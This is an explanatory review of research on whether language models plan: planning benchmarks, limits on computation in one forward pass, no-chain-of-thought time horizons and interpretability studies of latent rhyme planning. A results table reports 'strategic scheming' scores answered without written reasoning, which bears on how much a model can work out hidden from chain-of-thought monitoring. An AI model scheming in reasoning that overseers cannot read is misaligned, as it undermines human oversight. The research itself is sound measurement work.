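Language models need far more computing than planners do. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues give no costs in dollars, but they say the language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

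### Familiar puzzles under new names

A model can't have memorised the answers to newly written tasks, but the eight domains are public and some are decades old. The model may have read a general method for solving Blocksworld and need only apply it to new blocks. Random names were meant to prevent this too.

The random strings only partly hid the puzzles. Google's models show their reasoning text, which let Corrêa and colleagues see that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the puzzle behind the strings. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the rules about squares and pushing. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

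With random names, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks both in the four domains it didn't recognise (134, down from 141) and in the four it did (97, down from 104). If recognition explained its success, the loss should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise, so there is no sign that recognition raised its score.

The comparison is limited because a model can use what it knows about a domain without naming it in the reasoning text. The scores are also noisy, since each model had only one attempt per task. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner. This noise could easily hide a true difference of a few tasks between the two groups.

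A more important limit is which domains went unrecognised. Of the 134 tasks that Gemini solved in those domains, 119 came from Childsnack, Miconic and Spanner, where repeating a routine can complete much of a task, and the other 15 came from Rovers. Gemini evidently can read unfamiliar rules, find a routine that satisfies them and carry it out over a long plan. Approximate retrieval, as the PlanBench group described it in 2024, can't easily explain this, because neither the words nor the particular tasks were available to retrieve. There is less evidence that Gemini can solve problems that are both unfamiliar and full of conflicts between actions, which Kambhampati and colleagues consider the real test of planning.

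Recent papers still cite old results, which can make them hard to reconcile with new ones. Debnath and colleagues begin an October 2026 paper by claiming that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning benchmarks. That may have been true of the models and tasks in the study they cite, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of Corrêa's tasks.

### A corridor with one box

Some recent tests still find sharp limits. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a box between them. The only solution is to keep walking in the same direction. The corridors were drawn in text characters, ranged from 5 to 100 squares long, and each appeared in four orientations. They tested three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

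All three did worse as the corridors grew. Their performance declined consistently beyond about 25 moves, and they failed almost completely on the long corridors. The paper suggests that this reflects a fundamental limit on forward planning.

Miscounting may be a simpler explanation for the failures. A corridor has no alternative routes to compare, so the only difficulty is writing the right number of moves. The scoring required an exact match, so 49 moves instead of 50 counted as a failure. Monti and colleagues trace most errors to counting and show how a small error rate would accumulate. If a model miscounts each square with probability p, it gets a corridor of length ℓ right with probability about (1 − p)^ℓ. With p = 0.02, the chance of success is about 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. The formula is only a rough guide, since GPT-5-mini had an unexplained peak around length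 50.

A second experiment, with tools, supports this interpretation. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and a conventional planner then found the moves. Accuracy became more regular but improved only modestly. The description had a syntax error in just seven of 320 trials. In most of the failures, GPT-5-mini described a corridor of the wrong length, and the planner solved the corridor as described. Vertical corridors caused more errors than horizontal ones, even though their plans are equally simple, which also suggests that the model has difficulty reading the drawing.

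SokoBench and Corrêa's study both tested DeepSeek-R1. In Corrêa's study it solved 157 tasks, including ten full Sokoban puzzles. The PDDL files in that study listed each task's objects and facts in words, so the model didn't have to count characters in a drawing. SokoBench also limited each response to 32,768 tokens, and its models sometimes repeated the same reasoning until they hit that limit. It didn't test the largest models either. Its 25-move threshold is best taken as a finding about three models counting squares, since several models in Corrêa's study wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps.

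### The parts of planning

It is hard to tell from an invalid plan why a model failed. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) separately tests the pieces of reasoning that a planning program performs. Its 1,040 questions cover 13 domains and fall into eight types. For example, a model may have to list every action that is currently possible, state what an action would change, find the first step that fails in a plan, or name something that can never become true. Programs check all the answers.

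The 15 models included GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss 120B, but not GPT-5 or any Gemini model. o1-preview was the best overall, with very uneven results:

| Question | o1-preview |
|---|---|
| What does this action change? | 89% |
| Which action brings the goal closer? | 80% |
| Which fact can never become true? | 66% |
| Which fact must become true in every plan? | 56% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 44% |
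| Where does this plan first fail? | 26% |
| Which action can never become possible? | 12% |

Some of these scores understate what the models could do. A list of possible actions scored zero if it left out an action or included an extra one, and partial credit would have raised o1-preview's score from 44% to 57%. When o1-preview gave the wrong position for the first failing step, it was off by one step 86% of the time.

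Kokel and colleagues also limited most models to 1,000 tokens of output and the GPT-oss models to 4,000. That is very little for a reasoning model. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 65,000 tokens on one of Corrêa's tasks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5% on listing possible actions, while DeepSeek V3, a conventional model from the same company, scored 21%. DeepSeek-R1 is trained to reason at length, and it probably did worse because it ran out of tokens. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what reasoning models can do with a higher limit.

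Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the same questions to newer open models, with and without a chain of thought. These were small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, none with more than 27 billion parameters. The team fitted statistical models borrowed from educational testing to the pattern of right and wrong answers, and the best fit involved two separate abilities. The chance of a correct answer is a product:

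P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's demands on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance of getting one part right and a 30% chance of getting the other right answers correctly 27% of the time.

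Larger models and a chain of thought improved answers to local questions, such as which actions are possible and what they change. They barely improved answers to questions about everything that could happen later, such as which facts are unreachable and which must occur in every plan. Running the models inside an agent program that kept files of visited states and dead ends barely helped either. This pattern may not hold for much larger models, but it fits o1-preview's poor record on impossible Blocksworld goals.

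It also suggests how a model could write good plans and still do badly on these questions. A planner needs to find only one sequence of actions that works, but showing that a fact can never become true requires ruling out every sequence, so a plausible first guess helps little. Corrêa's 360 tasks largely don't test this second skill, because a model earned credit only by producing a valid plan.

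## How much planning fits in one forward pass

The best models in Corrêa's study wrote at length before giving a plan. A model that has to start its plan immediately produces the first token in a single forward pass, which uses the same layers whether the problem has three blocks or 477.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue from this limit that a system that takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is a yes/no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A program that searches for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but if the theorem doesn't follow, the search may never end. No time limit fixed in advance is enough for every such question. A language model asked for a bare "yes" or "no" replies after one forward pass, however hard the question is, so some of its answers cannot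 come from a completed search.

The argument applies only to direct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues say that asking for a chain of thought, or training a model on worked steps, changes the original prompt or training. A reasoning model writes such steps by default, so its computing time can grow with the difficulty of the problem.

Even for direct answers, the argument shows only that a fixed amount of computation can't handle every problem. The planning programs in Corrêa's study stopped after 30 minutes, so they could never finish some tasks, but they were still planning. Likewise, a network with enough layers for five dependent steps could work through a problem that needs four.

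### Counting sequential steps

A forward pass can do a large amount of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that depend on earlier results. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but these can be done in three rounds by adding several pairs at once. Following eight signposts is harder to speed up this way, because each one gives the location of the next.

Complexity theorists study this limit by comparing a network with a circuit of simple operations. The circuit's depth is the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' summary of this research, a circuit can reproduce a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and the circuit's depth either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions. Logarithmic growth is very slow, since going from a thousand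 tokens to a million only doubles the logarithm.

Computer scientists widely believe that circuits this shallow can't solve some problems that have reasonably fast step-by-step solutions. One of these problems is planning in a Markov decision process, where each action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. If the conjecture is right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve all such planning problems in one pass, however it is trained.

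We can infer little about a particular task from this result. It rests on an unproven conjecture, and because it applies to inputs that grow without limit, it doesn't set a maximum number of blocks or actions. It also applies to the hardest cases of a problem, while many ordinary cases have shortcuts. In Blocksworld, for example, a planner can avoid most of the search by putting every block on the table before building the goal.

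Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined a measure for actual models called opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model the readable points are tokens, so the measure gives the depth of one forward pass. Combining two numbers or applying a simple function to one number counts as one step. Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

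- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps: a multiplication and an activation function.
- The second takes 4: a multiplication, two rounds of addition to sum four numbers, and an activation function.
- The output takes 3: a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

The total is 9 steps, which is an upper bound because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable in general.

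For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives at most 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, which is only 2.6 times as many steps for about 27 times the parameters. The length of the text matters even less, since the larger model's bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, and doubling the text therefore adds 20 steps. Each step is a single arithmetic operation, and an inference such as "A has to wait until B is on C" may need a great many of them.

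Sheffield and colleagues refined the measure, and the version of their paper on the Redwood Research blog gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

The width is the number of values in each token's vector, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width would add 240 steps, while doubling the number of layers would add 5,160. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth has grown little in recent years.

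A developer can also increase depth without adding parameters by running the same layers more than once in each pass, a design called a looped transformer or recurrent depth. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice and so works like a 44-layer model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun using recurrent depth in Astra. OpenAI said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that the number of loops is small. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that a company might later raise that number with little retraining, although some experimental looped models became unstable when run for more loops than in training.

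The same article quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked specialists in circuit complexity about such limits. They told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low, and he called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Theory therefore shows that a limit exists, but experiments are needed to find where it is for planning.

### Choosing the first step

Writing one token at a time does not rule out planning. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

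P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A model that gets every factor right will therefore write good plans. The difficulty is that the right value for the first factor may depend on how the plan has to end. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that isolates this difficulty. Several arms of equal length leave a start node, and only one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists the connections, the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path. In this small version, the start is S and the goal is F:

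B→C, S→G, D→E, H→K, S→A, E→F, G→H, S→D, A→B

Three connections leave S, to A, D and G, and nothing about them shows which one leads to the goal, F. Working back from F gives the path S, D, E, F, because only E leads to F, only D leads to E, and S leads to D. Once the model has written D, it can find each remaining step by looking up the single connection that leaves the current node. D is the only token that requires looking ahead, and the model has to do all of that work before writing it.

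Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a transformer and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, on graphs of this kind. Both failed completely on new graphs from the same distribution. The researchers blame teacher forcing, the standard training method, in which the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens instead of its own output. When the network learns to predict E, for example, its input already contains S and D, so it can find E by looking up the connection from D without considering the goal.

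They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from his trainer. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later tokens about finding the whole path. It can then learn to work backward only from D, which proved too little. A network that knows only the shortcut has to guess the first step and then follow that arm to the end, so it would be right one time in three in the example above.

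This problem differs from the gradual accumulation of errors seen in the Sokoban corridors. When errors only accumulate, a program that detects mistakes and backs up could still recover a good plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such program could recover one from a network that has never learned to choose the first step. That claim is too strong for a graph with three arms, where a verifier and a few more attempts would soon find the path, although this outer loop would then be doing the search instead of the network.

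A different training method overcame the failure in some settings, so the cause was probably not a lack of layers. In that method, the network predicted several future tokens at once without seeing the correct earlier ones, so it couldn't use the shortcut. A network can evidently have the capacity to look ahead and still not learn to do so. But the experiment used only one artificial task. Large language models train on far more varied text, often followed by reinforcement learning, so they may learn to look ahead in other ways.

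### How far layers can see

If training does teach a network to search, how far it can search in one forward pass depends on how it uses its layers. The six-layer network described earlier moved one level up its tree with each layer, but a network can search faster by joining paths.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes how a transformer can search a graph in one forward pass. The vector for each node stores which other nodes can be reached from it within a certain number of steps. Suppose the vector for S stores that E is two steps away, and the vector for E stores a node two steps further on. One layer can combine the two, so that the vector for S includes the node four steps away. The range can double with every layer, from one step to two, four and eight.

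The trained networks in that study used this method, but they often merged smaller sets of nodes than they could have. They had more layers than they needed for their graphs, so training did not require them to merge the largest sets possible.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a formal result of the same kind. For any k of at least 3, it proves that a transformer with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each move:

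| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 20 | 131,073 |

The theorem behind these numbers assumes a model that can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Standard language models can't do this, so the numbers don't establish that depth is a minor obstacle for them. The look-ahead also only tests whether the goal is within range after a given move, and doesn't pick the shortest route.

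The most important condition for planning is that each vector must grow in proportion to the number of nodes in the graph. That is reasonable for a map whose nodes all appear in the prompt. In Blocksworld, each possible arrangement of the blocks is a node, but the prompt contains only the starting arrangement and the rules. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 ways, and ten blocks in about 59 million. A network can't keep a separate entry for each arrangement, so it must use a shortcut specific to the problem or search only some of them.

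### Answers without a chain of thought

Another way to find the limit is to stop models from writing any reasoning and see which problems they can still solve. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" means chain of thought), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. They used 43 benchmarks that covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, strategic reasoning and other subjects, and they used prompts and output format restrictions to keep the models from reasoning in text before answering. The study builds on earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, one of its co-authors.

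The team measured difficulty by the time people need, an approach that the testing organisation METR uses for longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Ward and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(a × log t + b)

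Here t is the time a person needs, a and b are fitted to the data, and σ again converts the result into a probability. Since a is negative, success becomes less likely as t grows. The horizon is the value of t at which the probability is one half, where log t = −b/a.

GPT-5.5's time horizon without a chain of thought was about three minutes. The team also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used in a successful attempt. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 succeeded on half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. A single pass can evidently replace a good deal of written reasoning, although a chain of thought may contain many tokens that the problem doesn't need.

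The horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. METR had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks that models could reason about in writing. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning rather than from what a model can do in one pass. The slow growth of depth in open models fits this explanation. The two studies used different tasks, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since every subject in the newer study had a doubling time longer than 182 days, ranging from 246 to 387.

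The three-minute figure is much less certain than the trend, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Human solving times were measured for only some of the benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest, although the trend was roughly the same with measured times alone. The figure may be too high because some questions test factual recall, which may take a person several minutes but needs little reasoning from a model that has memorised the fact. It may also be too low, because reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately.

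### Astra and the puzzle results

The same team later tested Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Either estimate would be far above the earlier trend, from which the team had expected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028.

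The estimate depends heavily on the assumed results of imaginary benchmarks. Astra got at least 98% of the answers right on ten benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to fit the curve properly. The short-answer benchmarks alone gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every task. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. In a separate check with tasks starting at two hours, three imaginary benchmarks gave a median estimate of 39 minutes, and twenty gave 16 minutes.

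The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on this assumption:

| Benchmark, without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup (following a chain of references) | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Strategic scheming, numerical answers | 68% | 92% |
| Strategic scheming, open-ended answers | 36% | 85% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% |
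| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The N-hop task most resembles the star-shaped graph, because each lookup depends on the one before. Astra answered every question correctly, including those with ten chained lookups. The two models had somewhat different prompts and settings, but the API recorded no hidden reasoning tokens for Astra, and different prompts are unlikely to explain gains of 30 or 40 points on so many benchmarks.

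The Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to test planning, is more like Blocksworld. The player moves balls between pegs to match a pattern. Astra's horizon was only about 20 seconds on this puzzle, around a minute on chess puzzles, and 15 to 32 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle in which the entries constrain one another. The overall figure of 15 to 40 minutes is a misleading measure of how much planning Astra can do in one pass, because it combines these puzzles with subjects in which a model can answer hard questions by recalling facts or recognising patterns.

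Greater depth may be part of the reason for Astra's improvement. When Ward's team tested open models, those with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the horizon. If this held, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. The team has little confidence in the 1.3 figure, because other differences between the models may have affected the results, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The depths of GPT-5.5 and Astra are not public.

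Another experiment suggests that depth isn't the only constraint. The team added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of Astra's prompts as filler. The network processes all the tokens of a prompt in the same pass, so filler adds positions for parallel work but almost no depth. With 500 filler numbers, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to 89%. Filler made little or no difference on several other benchmarks, and ten filler numbers lowered the score on the numerical scheming questions by 14 points.

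### Plans longer than one token

Most of the short-answer benchmarks come close to testing a single forward pass, because the answer is one token. Writing a plan takes many passes, even without a chain of thought, because the model runs another pass for each token. In the Astra study, adding six benchmarks with longer answers raised the adjusted estimate from 19 to 25 minutes.

How much these additional passes help depends on the order in which the model must write the steps. In the star-shaped graph they come too late, because the difficult choice is the first step. If the model could write the path backward from the goal, each pass would need only one lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained networks on reversed paths.

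Blocksworld requires less planning in the first pass than the star does. A model can begin by putting blocks on the table, which is rarely a serious mistake, and work out the order of the final tower in later passes. It can therefore write a long, valid plan without working it all out in the first pass. In Sokoban, the first push may trap a box permanently, so the first pass may have to take much more of the plan into account.

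## Evidence of planning inside the network

To find out whether a network plans during a forward pass, and not just how much planning could fit into one, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to prediction. They use the term "latent planning" for planning that exists only in the activations. Most of their experiments use rhyme and grammar instead of block-stacking problems, because rhyme and grammar let them look for one particular later word.

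### What a probe can show

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. To look for planning, a researcher records the activations at one position in each of many texts and trains the probe to predict something that comes later in the text. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied probes to the activations from which a model produces the first token of its response. They tested whether the probes could predict attributes of the whole response, such as its length, and treated success as evidence of "response planning".

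Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, consider this standard too loose. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but counting by twos takes no planning. A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. For example, a probe that distinguishes a request for an essay from a request for a yes-or-no answer can predict the length of the response, even if the network has not determined that length in advance.

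Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment in a form that let them check what the probe's predictions meant. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. From the last token of the prompt, a probe could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy in which 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B. They then replaced the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those activations had determined the choice, the new sentence should have contained the other prompt's animal. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

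The result doesn't completely rule out a plan, because the earlier tokens of the prompt kept their original activations and the network may have used those to arrive at the original animal. But the result does show that the probe's success didn't reliably indicate what the activations at the last token do.

Replacing activations in this way is called activation patching. It is one kind of causal intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers can also set an activation to zero or add a vector to it. Adding a vector is called steering.

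*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes another way to measure information about later tokens, without an intervention. On text from an artificial grammar, the computation before the first output token contained information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it also contained a good deal of information about later ones. This difference makes sense because a path depends on its destination. However, like a probe's accuracy, the result doesn't show that the network used the information.

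### Two conditions for a latent plan

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by cause and effect. The network must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept at a later position, beyond the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

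They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". The network may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later, which would be forward planning. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably doesn't help produce "is", and the network has retrieved the answer early without arranging the sentence around it.

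Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a similar definition but a different test. They look for features, patterns of activity that tend to correspond to one concept, and select those that raise the score of a word the model will write later. They then subtract a selected feature from the activations and have the model write the rest again. The feature counts as planning if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later word changes, and the later word disappears. If the feature matters only immediately before the later word, they call it improvisation. They don't classify cases where the new text is nonsense or the later word was already in the prompt.

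Unlike Nainani, Hanna and Ameisen also require the words leading up to the planned word to suit it. Interfering with a network can send its text in a new direction, and the later word may then disappear along with everything around it. Nainani's test could mistake this for planning, although choosing only features that promote the later word makes the mistake less likely.

### The carrot and the rabbit

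The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have written this line one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

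To trace the computation, Lindsey and colleagues trained an auxiliary model to imitate the network's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, few of which are active on any one text. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them most, and then worked out which features had influenced which others. From the word "rabbit", the trace led back to the line break at the end of the prompt:

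1. Features on the word "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with it.
2. These activate features for particular candidates, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features help raise the score of the word "rabbit".

The trace describes the auxiliary model, so the team tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The intervention worked only at the line break.

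The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing them made the model write "a powerful habit" instead of the comparison. The representation therefore influenced both the rhyme and the words leading to it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires.

Suppressing the representation of "rabbit" changed the line, which shows that the network was using it when writing without intervention. Injection is less informative because it shows only that the network can write towards a word supplied by someone else.

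In their broadest test, the team injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One of the successes they list ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the idea of a rabbit more than the word.

The experiments by Lindsey and colleagues are strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but they don't establish how often it does so without interference. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They say their tool may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. They also found their traces satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successful cases.

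### "An" before "accountant"

Claude's weights are private, so other researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. Hanna and Ameisen used five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and first tested a much shorter kind of plan. In one test, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer was "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun that determines which is correct.

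"A" was the right article for 353 of the 458 descriptions, and it is also more common in English, so the informative cases are the 105 that needed "an". The two smallest models always predicted "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

When the model reached "is", features for "accountant" were active and activated other features that promoted "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases a model had got wrong, multiplying the features for the planned noun by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not. The interventions had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the network can produce "a" by default.

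Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "accountant" raised the score of "an" directly, through a simple association between the two words. When they froze the other features, leaving only the direct path, the effect became much weaker, so most of it must have passed through intermediate features.

The network might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it would have nothing to plan. That explanation is less plausible for another of their tests, which included sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to write "is" because only one dog remains, and "is 1" is not a stock phrase. The models with 8 billion parameters or more made no mistakes with "is". Smaller models could do the subtraction but wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could find the answer but did not reliably prepare the sentence for it.

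The results were weaker in a Spanish version, in which models had to choose between "el" and "la". No model chose "la" correctly more than about 60% of the time, and changing the few planning features the researchers found had little effect. The English results meet both conditions for latent planning, but the planned word comes immediately after the word it influences.

### Couplets in open models

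Rhymes require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Unlike Claude, it started the second line with little sign of a plan for its ending. As the end approached, features that detect the last part of a line of verse led the network to bring in the rhyming sound from the first line.

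The researchers then turned down the features for that sound and turned up those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed.

To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each original line and its altered version, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the altered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there. It produced the rhyme about equally often from either line, so there was little evidence of backward planning.

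Nainani and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, complete the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed their test for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. The line rhymes and suits the subject as well as Claude's, so a good couplet is weak evidence that the model planned it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models with the difference between two averages. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they used

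steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

The researchers added this vector at a single token at the end of the first line and let the model continue. This changed Gemma2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced a correct rhyme without steering.

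Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the last word of the second line and having the model complete it without the first line. If the second line was written to lead up to an "-ight" rhyme, the model should often still end it that way. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and they completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme at similar rates. Steering also changed the choice between "a" and "an" before a noun in all 23 models. The team concludes that latent planning is universal and already present in models with a billion parameters.

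The studies disagree partly because they use different standards. Maar's test counts any result above chance, so it can detect planning that affects only some lines. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the altered words made the new rhyme easier to reach, and looked for a clear difference on average. The studies also used mostly different models and steered them differently.

Their more detailed findings agree more closely. In both studies, much of the planning seems to concern the last few words of a line. In four couplets from Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads (units within the attention part of a layer) accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect. These heads usually mattered only towards the end of the second line. In a small minority of Qwen-3's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the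 model wrote "in the night". When they added such features to unrelated stories, the larger models were more likely to write a whole phrase that suited the word.

### Where the network keeps the rhyme

A network can get the rhyme sound for the second line from "fright", which is already in the prompt, so it doesn't have to store a plan anywhere else. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families relied on the rhyme word in the prompt or, like Claude, on the line break.

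In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyming word of the second line much better from activations at the line break than from activations just after it. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The larger models' activations at the line break therefore contained an unusual amount of information about the coming rhyme.

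Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models used it. In one example, the first line ended "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and they replaced the activations at one token with those from a version that ended in "fear". One resulting second line was "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in every layer at the given token.

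| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3 27B relied on activations at the line break to choose its rhyme. When they patched those activations in the other models, none switched rhymes more than 7% of the time. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there had almost no effect, so the model got the rhyme from elsewhere.

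Patching a single layer of Gemma-3 27B at the line break redirected the rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the early layers, patching worked at the rhyming word and not at the line break. Around layer 30 this reversed. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads that carried the rhyme from the rhyming word to the line break. Replacing only the information that passed through these heads redirected 57% of the rhymes, while doing the same for random sets of heads redirected none.

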